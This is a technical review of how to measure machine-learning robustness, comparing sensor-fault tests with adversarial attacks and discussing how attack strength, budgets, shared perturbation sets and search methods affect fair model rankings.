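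| Change to the readings | Error with weights 5, −4 | Error with weights 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst change of up to 0.1 per reading | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.64 (standard deviation) | 0.07 (standard deviation) |
| Offset of 0.1 on the first sensor | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Offset of 0.1 on both sensors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both readings frozen at 0.2 when the true value is 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

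Smaller weights reduce the effect of noise by a factor of nine and the effect of an offset on one sensor by a factor of ten. They don't help with an offset that both sensors share or with a frozen recording, because the readings still agree and the correct temperature is no longer in the data. The class of a fault therefore doesn't determine whether smaller weights help. Both offsets are value faults at a constant 0.1, but an offset on one sensor behaves like an adversarial perturbation, while the same offset on both behaves like a real change in temperature.

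The type of fault that matters most also depends on what the model has to predict. Windmann and colleagues changed the transformer task so that models forecast only the oil temperature instead of all seven channels. In the 96-hour forecast, with the same inputs and faults, the most harmful class of fault switched from availability faults to value faults for all seven architectures tested. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the list of sensors alone whether adversarial training addresses the main weakness.

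### When relative and absolute error disagree

MuViS-C reports an apparently stronger result, but only part of it is carry-over. Brandt and colleagues trained a time-series transformer with PGD perturbations, and its average error under faults fell from 1.716 to 1.253 times its clean error. However, the model's tuning included some of the tested fault types, and much of the drop in the ratio comes from a higher clean error, as in the heart-rate data. Each clean error in the table is the error under faults divided by the ratio, in the dataset's own units.

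| Task and training | Clean error | Error under faults | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, ordinary | 6.9 | 12.52 | 1.817 |
| Heart rate, adversarial | 13.1 | 15.36 | 1.175 |
| Tyre temperature, ordinary | 3.8 | 8.17 | 2.157 |
| Tyre temperature, adversarial | 3.5 | 4.57 | 1.324 |

The ratio improves greatly on both tasks. For tyre temperature, the errors also fall, so the adversarially trained model is the better choice with or without a fault. For heart rate, adversarial training nearly doubles the clean error. The model's error then grows by a smaller proportion when a sensor fails, but its estimates are worse with or without a fault.

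The error under faults fell on three of the nine datasets, rose on four, and was the same to two decimal places on the other two. Brandt and colleagues also averaged the errors across datasets after dividing each by the best model's error. That average fell from 1.476 to 1.430, or by about 3%, while the average ratio for the same model and faults fell by 27%.

Better average performance did not always raise the severity at which a model first failed. For the larger of two particle sizes in the Beijing air data, the ordinary transformer first became no better than a constant guess when severity reached 0.25. Adversarial training lowered that threshold to 0.05, the lowest severity tested. On one of the racing-car datasets, it raised the threshold from 0.05 to 0.60.

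Training aimed directly at faults also gives only limited robustness. Brandt and colleagues tested sensor dropout, which blanks out whole channels at random during training. When a detector found the failed sensor and replaced its readings with their training average, the model's error was only 3.4% above its clean error, and it had the lowest ratio of faulty to clean error on every dataset. Without a detector, its error rose by an average of 48% across all ten fault types, and noise did the most damage. The model had learned to work without a sensor, which is different from handling misleading readings.

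No model ranked first on more than four of the ten faults. A transformer pretrained to repair simulated sensor failures did best on offsets, drift and hard faults, the adversarially trained model on the two kinds of gain error, and the tree-based XGBoost on noise and outliers. Robustness to sensor faults therefore combines several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. Noise is the fault that most resembles small adversarial perturbations, yet XGBoost handled it best without adversarial training, so this resemblance alone is not enough to predict which model will do best.

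### From fault robustness to adversarial robustness

A model that withstands faults may be no harder to attack. Hesse and colleagues compared transformers trained on the standard ImageNet with versions trained on ImageNet-21k. With the larger dataset, the average corruption score rose from 0.69 to 0.75, but the score under AutoAttack fell from 0.09 to 0.05. Both differences are significant only at the 10% level. In another comparison, networks pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned had a corruption score of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for ordinary networks. Their adversarial robustness also appeared to be higher under the simple attacks, at 0.24 compared with 0.16, but both groups scored 0.07 under AutoAttack.

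One explanation for this is the interference between features that Stevinson and colleagues describe. Natural inputs activate only a few features at once, so the features interfere little. An attacker can activate many features in a combination that natural data never produce. When Stevinson and colleagues gave a small network as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. A random fault would produce a harmful combination only by chance, so a network could do well on a fault test even with all of its interference intact.

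The mechanism explains only part of the behaviour of image classifiers. Interference between classes predicted the structure of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89 in vision transformers that compressed ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 in those with ten dimensions. Attacks on the less compressed networks must therefore rely largely on something other than interference.

### How closely must the fault resemble the training perturbation?

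Adversarial robustness is certain to carry over to a fault if a certificate proves that no change within a given budget alters the model's answer on an input, and the fault stays within that budget. For example, if an image is certified for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, camera noise that shifts no pixel by more than 8/255 cannot cause an error on it. There is no such guarantee if the model has only withstood an attack on the image, though a random fault is unlikely to cause an error if harmful changes are rare.

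Few of the benchmark faults stay within the perturbation budget used in training. Beyond that budget, a fault's pattern matters more than its size. Weak, independent noise on many readings most closely resembles the training perturbations, and the forecasting results show the clearest benefit for this kind of fault. A benefit is possible but less certain when one of several sensors has an offset or gain error. The other sensors' readings conflict with the faulty one's, and a model with smaller weights gives the faulty sensor less influence. There is little reason to expect a benefit when a fault makes the whole input consistently wrong, as a shared offset does, or when it removes information the model needs.

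An engineer who expects frozen or missing readings can train on similar failures instead. Windmann and colleagues tried this with seven training faults, none of which appears in the test. On the road data, where adversarial training had increased degradation, training on these faults reduced it in all three runs, by 0.025, 0.009 and 0.043. On the air-quality and wind-turbine data, the same training reduced average degradation in some runs and increased it in others.

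## Can adversarial scores be compared between models?

Adversarial scores can be compared between models when the attack comes about equally close to each model's worst case. A buyer who expects an attacker needs this comparison because it compares each candidate's own worst case under the same budget and rules.

Suppose model $f$ keeps 60% accuracy under attack and model $g$ keeps 50%. Each figure exceeds the model's true robust accuracy by the shortfall of the search, $h(f)$ or $h(g)$. Apart from sampling error, the true lead of $f$ in percentage points is

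$$10-h(f)+h(g).$$

Neither shortfall can be negative, so a weak attack on $g$ can only make $f$'s lead look smaller than it is. The ranking can be wrong only if the attack on $f$ missed more than 10 points. A tester with limited computing time should therefore spend most of it on the model in first place. Testers usually attack every model with the same settings, but those settings may attack one model strongly and another weakly.

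### Identical settings, unequal attacks

Dong, Fu and colleagues attacked eight CIFAR-10 models with the same settings for each in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020). The table gives the accuracy of four of them at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign method, and BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without the random start. NES doesn't need the model's weights. It estimates the gradient from the model's class scores, here with up to 20,000 queries per image.

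| Model | FGSM | BIM | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.0% | 48.3% | 65.5% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 60.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| Diverse ensemble | 56.0% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Random self-ensemble | 29.0% | 23.5% | 79.7% |

The diverse ensemble ties with PGD training under FGSM but falls 36 points behind under BIM. They tied because FGSM is a weak attack and missed most of the perturbations that harm the ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of this type of defence to 0% with a smaller perturbation budget.

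The random self-ensemble adds random noise inside the network. It ranks first among the eight models under NES but behind both adversarially trained models under BIM. NES compares the model's scores at nearby points, and the variation from the model's own randomness can be much larger than the difference between those scores. Suppose a small step changes a score by 0.001, while the randomness changes it by about 0.05 from one query to the next. The attacker would have to repeat the comparison 5,000 times, using 10,000 queries, to reduce the noise to the size of the difference. For BIM, Dong and colleagues averaged the gradient over the randomness, which an attacker with the model's weights could also do.

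Tree ensembles such as XGBoost cause a different problem, because their output is constant between thresholds. For example, a single tree might estimate 70 beats per minute if a pulse reading is below 0.50 and 90 if it is above. At a reading of 0.49 the gradient is zero, so PGD may never change the reading. The tester would then record no harm, although raising the reading by 0.02 adds 20 beats per minute to the estimate.

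An attack on a tree has to work with the thresholds directly. For a single tree, the tester can list every leaf, work out which ones the input could reach within the budget, and pick the most harmful. Because this search is exact, the bias reverses if the tester then uses PGD on a neural network. PGD understates the network's worst-case harm, so the comparison favours the network. In a large ensemble, the leaves of different trees combine in too many ways to list. The fixed-fault test in MuViS-C needs only each model's output, so it can rank XGBoost beside neural networks without any of these adjustments.

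Even among ordinary networks, the ranking of models can depend on what the attack is designed to maximise. Yu and colleagues attacked six models of land-cover change. Each model first marks which pixels changed, then combines that mask with land-cover labels to produce the final map. The figures show how much of its clean score on the final map each model lost, averaged over four datasets.

| Model | PGD against the final map | PGD against the change mask | Margin attack on the final map |
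|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 85.36% | 73.33% | 74.47% |
| ChangeMamba | 89.69% | 83.45% | 67.46% |
| FoBa | 85.20% | 87.47% | 68.52% |

ChangeMamba loses the most of the six models under the first attack and the least under the margin attack, which narrows the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. FoBa loses the least when PGD targets the final map, but it loses more when the attack targets its change mask. If the tester keeps the strongest of the three attacks on each model, FoBa loses 87.47% and HRSCD4 loses 85.36%, so FoBa no longer ranks first.

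### How hard should the tester attack?

A published attack may be much weaker than it could be. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm, controlled by a neural network from camera images, against an attack that places a coloured patch in the scene. Jiang compared the patch released by the attack's designers with two retrained versions, which differ from each other only in the optimisation step size. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts.

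| Patch | Moving a can into a bin | Fitting a nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| Released version | 17.5% | 68.0% |
| Retrained, published step size of 0.0001 | 18.5% | 70.0% |
| Retrained, step size of 0.005 | 2.5% | 47.5% |

A larger step size reduced success on the can task from 18.5% to 2.5%, with the same number of passes through the training data. Success had already fallen to 3.0% at a step size of 0.0005.

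The weak setting also greatly exaggerated the benefit of a defence. Jiang fine-tuned the part of the network that processes images so that it would react less to the patch. At the published step size, the fine-tuned network succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on the can task, 35.5 percentage points more than the original. At the largest step size, it still did better than the original, but it succeeded in only 9.5% of attempts and its lead shrank to 7 points.

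Fine-tuning had cut the gradients to about a tenth of their size while roughly preserving their direction. This does not slow PGD, because the length of its steps does not depend on the gradient's size. An attack that moved in proportion to the gradient would take much shorter steps on the fine-tuned network, so that network would face an easier test under the same settings.

A tester calibrates an attack by increasing the effort put into it until the model's score stops falling. Jiang did this for a second attack, which uses PGD to make small changes to the camera images in two of every seven consecutive queries to the network. Success on the can task was 78% with 50 PGD steps, 56% with 200 and 64% with 500. The last two results differ by only 4 attempts out of 50, and repeating one such test changed its result by as much, so Jiang chose 200 steps.

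The attack setting calibrated on one type of robot controller did not suit another. The network predicts each movement several times, and Jiang tested whether taking the median of these predictions is safer than taking their weighted mean. On the first controller, the median raised the robot's success rate under the 200-step attack from 60% to 90%. On the second, both versions scored 0%. When Jiang reduced the attack to 20 steps, the second controller succeeded in 59.5% of attempts with the median and 1.0% with the mean. The weaker attack shows a real difference in how much effort an attacker needs, but it doesn't estimate the worst case, because an attacker who can run 200 steps defeats both versions.

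A simple fault can do as much damage as the calibrated attack. When Jiang replaced the camera images in two of every seven queries with blank frames, success on the can task fell from 100% to 51%, close to the 56% under attack. With three blank queries in seven, it fell to 12.0%, compared with 33.5% under attack. Blanking a frame changes pixel values by far more than the attack's limit of 0.03. Motion blur, partial occlusion and a frozen camera did much less damage, each lowering success by at most 8 percentage points.

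With two of seven queries affected, the median recovered 75% to 82% of the success lost to the attack, but only 37% of the success lost to blank frames. A network that receives a blank image often outputs a wrong movement that doesn't stand out from its other predictions, so the median doesn't filter it out. The blank-frame result comes from one task in simulation and may not hold for other robots.

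### Rankings that change with the budget

The ranking of two models can also change with the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more accurate than PGD training at a budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) found a similar reversal between two versions of ResNet152, a large ImageNet network. At a test budget of 4/255, the version trained on perturbations of up to 4/255 kept 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the version trained on perturbations of up to 16/255 kept 41.0%. The second version was more robust at 8/255.

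Both teams therefore recommend comparing whole curves of accuracy against budget. For each image, the tester searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The accuracy at any budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images for which this smallest budget is larger than $\varepsilon$. Here is an invented example with five images and budgets in units of 1/255. A value of 0 means that the model is wrong without any attack.

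| Model | Smallest harmful perturbations | Accuracy at 1 | Accuracy at 4 | Accuracy at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 12, 15 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Model B leads at budgets of 1 and 8, and model A leads at 4. Two papers that each tested only one budget could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Liu and colleagues explain a published disagreement this way. One team had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks and another had found no advantage, but the two had used different budgets. If two curves cross, neither model is more robust overall, and the buyer has to decide how large a perturbation an attacker could use undetected.

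Curves of accuracy against perturbation budget still depend on the attack. At 4/255, the two versions of ResNet152 kept 49.6% and 48.8% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, but AutoAttack put them 5.7 points apart. PGD had overstated accuracy by at least 2.9 points for the first and 7.8 for the second, even though both were adversarially trained. If an attack becomes less successful with a larger budget, its search is failing. Testers can't see this in a curve built from the smallest successful perturbation found for each image, because such a curve can never rise as the budget grows.

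Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries at a fixed budget. This second curve distinguishes a model that fails after 10 steps from one that fails after 100, even if both end at zero accuracy.

### RobustBench

Another remedy is to admit only models that a standard attack can test reliably. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, took this approach for the leaderboard of that name, which by 2021 held more than 120 evaluations of image classifiers. The organisers fixed the $\ell_\infty$ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They run AutoAttack on the submitted models themselves, and mark an entry as unverified if its designers have supplied only their own result. A model must meet three conditions:

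- its gradients with respect to the input are not zero in general;
- it always gives the same output for the same input;
- it does not solve an optimisation problem each time it makes a prediction.

The second condition avoids ambiguity about what counts as a broken image, as well as a weak attack. Suppose a randomised classifier labels a perturbed image correctly on 90% of its runs. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one error, so whether the image counts as broken depends on how many attempts the rules allow.

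These conditions exclude tree ensembles, models that round their inputs to a few levels, and defences that rely on randomness, including some certified ones. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and plan to lift them if someone develops a reliable standard attack for the excluded models. Excluding models with zero gradients matters little for photographs, because they knew of no competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone. But a similar rule for sensor data would exclude XGBoost, which had the second-lowest relative degradation in MuViS-C.

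AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets all three conditions, as it did for a k-Winners-Take-All network that it scored at 18.50%. The gradient-free Square Attack had lowered this network's accuracy by more than 10 points beyond the other attacks. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the score to 7.40%. The organisers then added an automatic warning for any model on which Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. In 2021, the k-Winners-Take-All network was the only flagged entry.

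The leaderboard also accepts results from outside attacks. The top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 were as follows.

| Rank | AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.58% | 66.56% | Yes |
| 2 | 65.88% | 65.87% | Yes |
| 3 | 64.64% | 64.58% | No |

An additional attack lowered the leader's score by only 0.02 points, and its lead over second place is 0.69. The order of these two would be wrong only if a stronger attack could lower the leader's score by at least another 0.69 points. That is possible, but attacks often agree closely on adversarially trained networks. On one such network that researchers had attacked many times, the two best attacks differed by 0.03 points. The size of the test set is a more ordinary concern, since the lead amounts to 69 images out of 10,000 and a fresh sample might reverse the order.

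The last column matters when comparing training methods, because extra data improves both clean and robust accuracy. A buyer who only wants the most robust network can ignore the column.

### Can everyone share one set of adversarial inputs?

Testing every model on the same saved set of perturbed inputs may not make the attacks equal, because the inputs depend on the model used to generate them.

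The linear classifier with 10,000 readings, which a well-aimed change of 0.005 per reading brings to its boundary, shows what goes wrong. Suppose $f$ and $g$ are both classifiers of this kind, and their weights have the same sign on 55% of the readings. The perturbation made for $f$ lowers $f$'s score by 0.5. On $g$, 5,500 of the changes are harmful and 4,500 are helpful, so the score falls by

$$(5{,}500-4{,}500)\times0.00005=0.05.$$

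The classifiers are equally vulnerable, since a perturbation of the same size made for $g$ would also bring $g$ to its boundary. But on the shared inputs, $f$ appears ten times as sensitive.

Yu and colleagues measured this effect by testing each land-cover model on the perturbations made for the other five. The table shows what percentage of its clean score each of three models lost.

| Model used to make the perturbations | Loss for HRSCD4 | Loss for BGSNet | Loss for CPGNet |
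|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 85.36% | 0.53% | 0.80% |
| BGSNet | 0.59% | 89.20% | 12.76% |
| CPGNet | 0.87% | 26.59% | 89.59% |

Each model does worst on its own perturbations, so choosing which model a shared set is made for also decides which model scores lowest. Across all six models, the average loss was 88.11% on a model's own perturbations and 4.43% on those made for another model. Transfer was strongest from CPGNet to BGSNet, which use the same type of image encoder, and about half as strong in the other direction. A shared set can therefore also lower the scores of models similar to the one it was made for. These figures are for a budget of 2/255, and Yu and colleagues did not try to make the perturbations transferable.

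An undefended model can score higher than a defended one when both are tested on the same perturbed images. Dong and colleagues used the TRADES model to make perturbed images for the other seven CIFAR-10 models. With one transfer method and a budget of 8/255, an undefended ResNet-56 classified 73.3% of them correctly and the PGD-trained network 70.0%. Under a direct BIM attack at the same budget, the undefended network scored 0.0% and the PGD-trained one 48.3%. Croce and colleagues similarly found that perturbations made for robust networks transferred well to other robust networks and poorly to undefended ones.

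The result of a transfer test also depends on the budget. With the same transfer method, half of the images fooled the ordinary network at a budget of 0.052 and the PGD-trained network at 0.056. Between those budgets, the PGD-trained network is more accurate, which is the reverse of their ranking at 8/255 (about 0.031).

A shared set of perturbations suits a buyer who expects attackers to reuse a published one, such as a patch they can download and print. The score measures how each model handles those particular inputs, so it shouldn't replace a test of each model's own worst case.

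### Test sets filtered against one model

The same bias arises when test designers select difficult examples instead of perturbing them. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of examples and make their mistakes independently. If the designers keep only the examples that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 80%.

ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that are hard for ResNet50, a common image classifier. Liu and colleagues used it to test ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three related networks.

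| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| ResNet101 | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| ResNet152 | 6.4% | 5.4% |

On ImageNet-A, adversarial training appears to help ResNet50 but hurt the two larger networks. ResNet50 is probably the exception because the photographs were chosen from those that the ordinary ResNet50 misclassified. VGG13, an older network that is six points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet50 on the standard ImageNet images, also outscores it on ImageNet-A, with 2.2%.

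Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this bias by filtering four language test sets with each of 18 models. They trained many simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal representation of the text, removed the examples that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated this on the rest. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining examples.

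The rankings changed with the choice of filtering model. A model never rose in rank when the same pretrained model had been used as the filter, and all but the weakest models fell by several places. Part of the instability arose because scores were so close together after filtering that a few answers could change the order. On one task with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the remaining examples, so some of the supposedly correct answers were in doubt.

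ANLI, a test set that people wrote to fool particular models, gives clearer evidence of bias against the targeted model. In the second and third rounds, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored about as well as random guessing on those rounds, but Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. A model that didn't understand the task would score at chance, so a score below chance reflects how the writers chose the examples.

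Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, which would spread the disadvantage. A tester could likewise pool the perturbations made for every model in a comparison. But a model added later would have an easier test than the others, because none of the perturbations would have been made for it. The tester would have to attack each new model, add the resulting perturbations to the pool, and again show that the attack was as strong as the earlier ones.

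## Can a test search for the worst case among realistic faults?

A tester can keep the formula of a realistic fault and search for the version that harms a model most, such as the worst angle for a tilted camera or the worst channel and severity for a drifting sensor. This search finds failures that random draws miss, while keeping the perturbation close to what equipment or weather could produce. But the more the choice of fault depends on the model, the less two models' scores are based on the same inputs.

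| Test | What the model influences | What all models share |
|---|---|---|
| Average over random draws of a fault | Nothing | Every perturbed input |
| Maximum over a fixed grid of faults | Which result becomes the score | Every perturbed input |
| Search over a fault's parameters | Which faults the tester tries | The fault's formula and its limits |
| Free optimisation within a budget | Every number in the perturbation | The budget |

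Replacing the average with a maximum keeps the inputs the same for all models, but the score no longer reflects how common the harmful faults are. A search over fault parameters can find faults that a fixed grid misses. However, each model is then tested on different inputs, and a weak search can make a model look more robust than it is. Free optimisation covers the most perturbations, although few of them may resemble real failures.

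### A shared grid of 4,400 faults

The racing-car datasets in MuViS-C have 22 sensor channels. Applying ten failure modes at 20 severities to each channel gives $10\times22\times20=4{,}400$ test conditions, and Brandt and colleagues ran every model on all of them. Their main scores average the results, and the baseline crossing severity captures the worst case.

The model with the lowest average error can differ from the one that does best in the worst case. On the tyre-temperature data, XGBoost has the lowest average error under faults, 4.44, against 5.66 for the transformer trained with sensor dropout. But at least one fault makes XGBoost no better than a constant guess at severity 0.05, while the transformer doesn't reach that point until severity 0.20. Across all nine datasets, XGBoost has the best mean rank on average error (2.3) but the sixth best on the worst-case measure (5.6). The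 worst-case differences between models are not statistically significant, however ($p=0.187$). Many models share the lowest possible value of 0.05, so the measure often cannot separate them.

A grid can also miss failures between its points. In MuViS-C, neighbouring severities of an offset are 0.15 standard deviations apart, and a model could fail only in a narrower band. Combinations of faults are a bigger obstacle. There are 231 pairs of channels, and each channel can have any of 200 faults, so testing every pair would take

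$$231\times200\times200=9{,}240{,}000$$

conditions instead of 4,400. At that size, a tester has to sample or search.

### Rotated and shifted photographs

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) compared several ways of finding a harmful rotation and shift for each image. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width in each direction. Only three numbers define each change: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift.

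The simplest test draws one combination of angle and shift at random. A worst-of-ten test draws ten and keeps the one on which the model does worst. The full grid covers all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps towards higher loss, as PGD does with pixels. The table gives the accuracy of networks after ordinary training and after adversarial training under the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

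| Test | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 92.6% | 80.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| One random change | 60.9% | 58.3% | 94.2% | 88.0% |
| Worst of ten | 20.1% | 19.4% | 73.3% | 51.2% |
| Gradient search | 62.7% | 33.2% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Full grid | 2.8% | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.2% |

On ImageNet, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 76.0% on unchanged images to 63.4% with one random change, 47.8% with the worst of ten and 31.4% with the full grid.

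The worst-of-ten result also shows that errors are spread unevenly across images. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 60.9% chance of being classified correctly under a random change, only $0.609^{10}$, or 0.7%, would be classified correctly under all ten. The actual figure was 20.1%, so the model classifies some images correctly under most changes. The full grid still found errors on most of those images, so harmful combinations exist for them but are rare.

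Even with 200 steps, the gradient search did no better than one random draw on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a search that climbs from its starting point gets stuck, and flat stretches, where it has no slope to follow. PGD usually works much better when it can change each pixel separately.

The weak search also ranked the two networks incorrectly on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network scored 29 points higher than the adversarially trained one under the weak search, but 3 points lower under the full grid. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network scored slightly higher than the ordinary one under the weak search, but 25 points lower under the full grid.

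With only three parameters, the tester can use a simple grid search. The grid applies the same 775 changes to every network, so it belongs in the second row of the first table, except that the tester takes the maximum separately for each image. The main weakness is that the grid can miss worse changes between its points, which the tester can check for with a finer grid. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that accuracy was only slightly lower on a grid of 7,500 changes than on a coarser one.

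### Guided search on a screw detector

Grids quickly become impractical as a fault gains parameters. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three models that locate screws for a robot at the Danish Technological Institute. They altered pictures of laptops by adding a soft-edged spot of changed colour. Seven numbers set the spot's position, radius, softness and colour. A grid with ten values for each number would contain ten million spots per image.

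Isaku and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 40 random spots, tests them on the model, and produces new ones by combining and slightly altering the best. After 500 generations it has tested 20,000 spots. The algorithm looks for spots that lower the model's confidence, make it misplace the screw, and are small and faint. These goals conflict, so it returns a set of spots that balance them differently. As a baseline, they ran random search with the same limits and number of trials.

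They also tested each model on the spots found for the other two. The table shows the percentage of spots that caused a detection failure on 25 images that none of the models had seen in training.

| Model tested | Guided, for origSCDM | Guided, for noscrewSCDM | Guided, for fixtureSCDM | Random search, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| origSCDM | 42.9% | 29.8% | 18.4% | 24.3% |
| noscrewSCDM | 16.6% | 37.3% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
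| fixtureSCDM | 0.8% | 2.4% | 15.2% | 0.7% |

fixtureSCDM's failure rate was 0.7% under random search and 15.2% under guided search, about 22 times as high, whereas origSCDM's rate nearly doubled. Random search therefore exaggerated the gap between these two models, although both methods rank all three models in the same order.

The order changes when all three models receive the same set of spots. noscrewSCDM fails most often on the spots found for it. On the spots found for fixtureSCDM, origSCDM fails more often than fixtureSCDM itself, 18.4% against 15.2%. So a search aimed at another model can expose weaknesses in origSCDM.

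The failure rate of 42.9% is the share of returned spots that caused a failure, not the share of images on which the search found one. The algorithm is designed to keep some faint, harmless spots, which count toward the total. If only one of the 40 spots on an image causes a failure, that image's failure rate is only 2.5%, whereas a worst-case score would count the whole image as a failure. Two models could therefore have the same number of vulnerable images but quite different failure rates.

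Isaku and colleagues also ran a larger test on 802 images, in which guided search reached failure rates of 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4%, compared with 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% for random search. This is stronger evidence that guided search finds more failures. It is less suitable for comparing the models, because each model was tested on different images, taken from its own training data. The 25 shared images allow a fairer comparison, but they are a small sample.

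### Is the worst fault still realistic?

Isaku and colleagues set the limits on their spots with advice from industrial partners, and they argue that small changes are more likely in practice than large ones. That is plausible for lighting, but a small change can be rare. A faint spot of exactly the wrong colour beside a screw may occur less often than strong glare across the whole laptop. Limits on each parameter do not guarantee that every combination within them is realistic.

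Another approach is to learn the range of real damage and search within it. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), Irshad, Lee and colleagues trained an image generator on 2,272 photographs of damaged traffic signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator takes a clean sign and a list of numbers, the damage code, and adds cracks, dirt, rust or fading. The search starts from a random code and tries 30 variations of it. If none causes a misclassification, the search continues from the most harmful one with wider variations, for up to 15 rounds.

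Across eight classifiers, the search succeeded on average 91.4% of the time on one dataset and 93.3% on another. In a separate test, a classifier without special training recognised 90.1% of signs with real damage. The two tests used different images, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the search does find damage that is much more harmful than usual.

The success rate also depends on how far the search may alter the code. Irshad and colleagues set that limit so that about 98% of attacks would succeed on the test set. In the last round, the search may change each number in the code by up to one and a half times its own size, which could produce damage unlike any in the photographs. Thirty-two people rated realism from 1 to 5, giving the simulated damage an average of 3.66, real signs 4.17, laser-beam attacks 2.17 and shadow attacks 1.66. The simulated damage is therefore fairly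 convincing, but the ratings don't measure how often such damage occurs.

Damage found by searching against one classifier often made the others misclassify signs too. The average success rate on the other classifiers was between about 45% and 64% on the first dataset, depending on which classifier was used in the search, and between 28% and 41% on the second. One likely reason is that visible damage hides parts of the sign that every classifier needs. Training on the simulated signs raised accuracy on signs with real damage from 90.1% to 95.4%, while training on common image corruptions raised it to 93.4%.

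*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, a test suite whose attacks come closer to free optimisation. They optimise the details of simulated fog and snow, along with JPEG compression, stretching and other distortions. Most of these attacks change images in ways that the usual limits on pixel values do not cover. The optimised snowflakes are fainter than those in random snow but cause more errors. Real snowflakes are not adjusted to a network, so the search can make a simulated fault much less realistic even if its formula remains realistic.

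Kang and colleagues test each attack at six strengths, add up a model's accuracy across them, and divide the total by that of networks trained against the same attack. This stops a very strong or weak attack from dominating the average. The type of perturbation matters in their results. Increasing the $\ell_\infty$ training budget eightfold raised the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average over ImageNet-UA's six attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.

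### How can a tester make the search fair?

Testing models on a shared grid gives them all the same inputs. If the test instead searches separately for each model's worst case, the comparison is fair only if the search comes about equally close to that worst case for every model. The gradient search on rotated images showed that using the same number of steps for each model does not ensure this.

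A search over fault parameters is easier to check than an attack on individual pixels. The tester can run a dense grid over the parameters on a few images and see how much higher the worst error is than the one the search found. The tester can also test each model on faults found for the others, because an offset of two standard deviations on the fourth channel is the same fault for every model. Suppose the search on model $f$ finds no fault that raises its error above 3, but a fault found for model $g$ raises $f$'s error to 5. The search on $f$ has then underestimated the worst-case error by at least 2, and the tester should extend it.

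Pooling the faults found for each model and scoring every model on all of them creates a shared grid. Each model added later needs its own search, as with pooled adversarial inputs.

### Scores between the mean and the maximum

A maximum can depend entirely on one fault that almost never happens, while an average can hide it. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, propose a sliding scale between the two. If $L$ is a model's loss under a randomly drawn perturbation of one input, the score is

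$$\big(\mathbb{E}[L^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$, the score is the mean loss. Larger values of $q$ give the biggest losses more weight, and as $q$ grows without limit, the score approaches the maximum loss among perturbations with nonzero probability.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead ignore a chosen share $\rho$ of the perturbations and take the highest loss among the rest:

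$$\min\{u:\ P(L>u)\le\rho\}.$$

Suppose two models face the same ten equally likely faults. Model A has a loss of 1 on nine of them and 10 on the last. Model B has a loss of 2 on five faults and 4 on the other five.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ($q=1$) | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| $q=2$ | 3.30 | 3.16 |
| $q=4$ | 5.62 | 3.41 |
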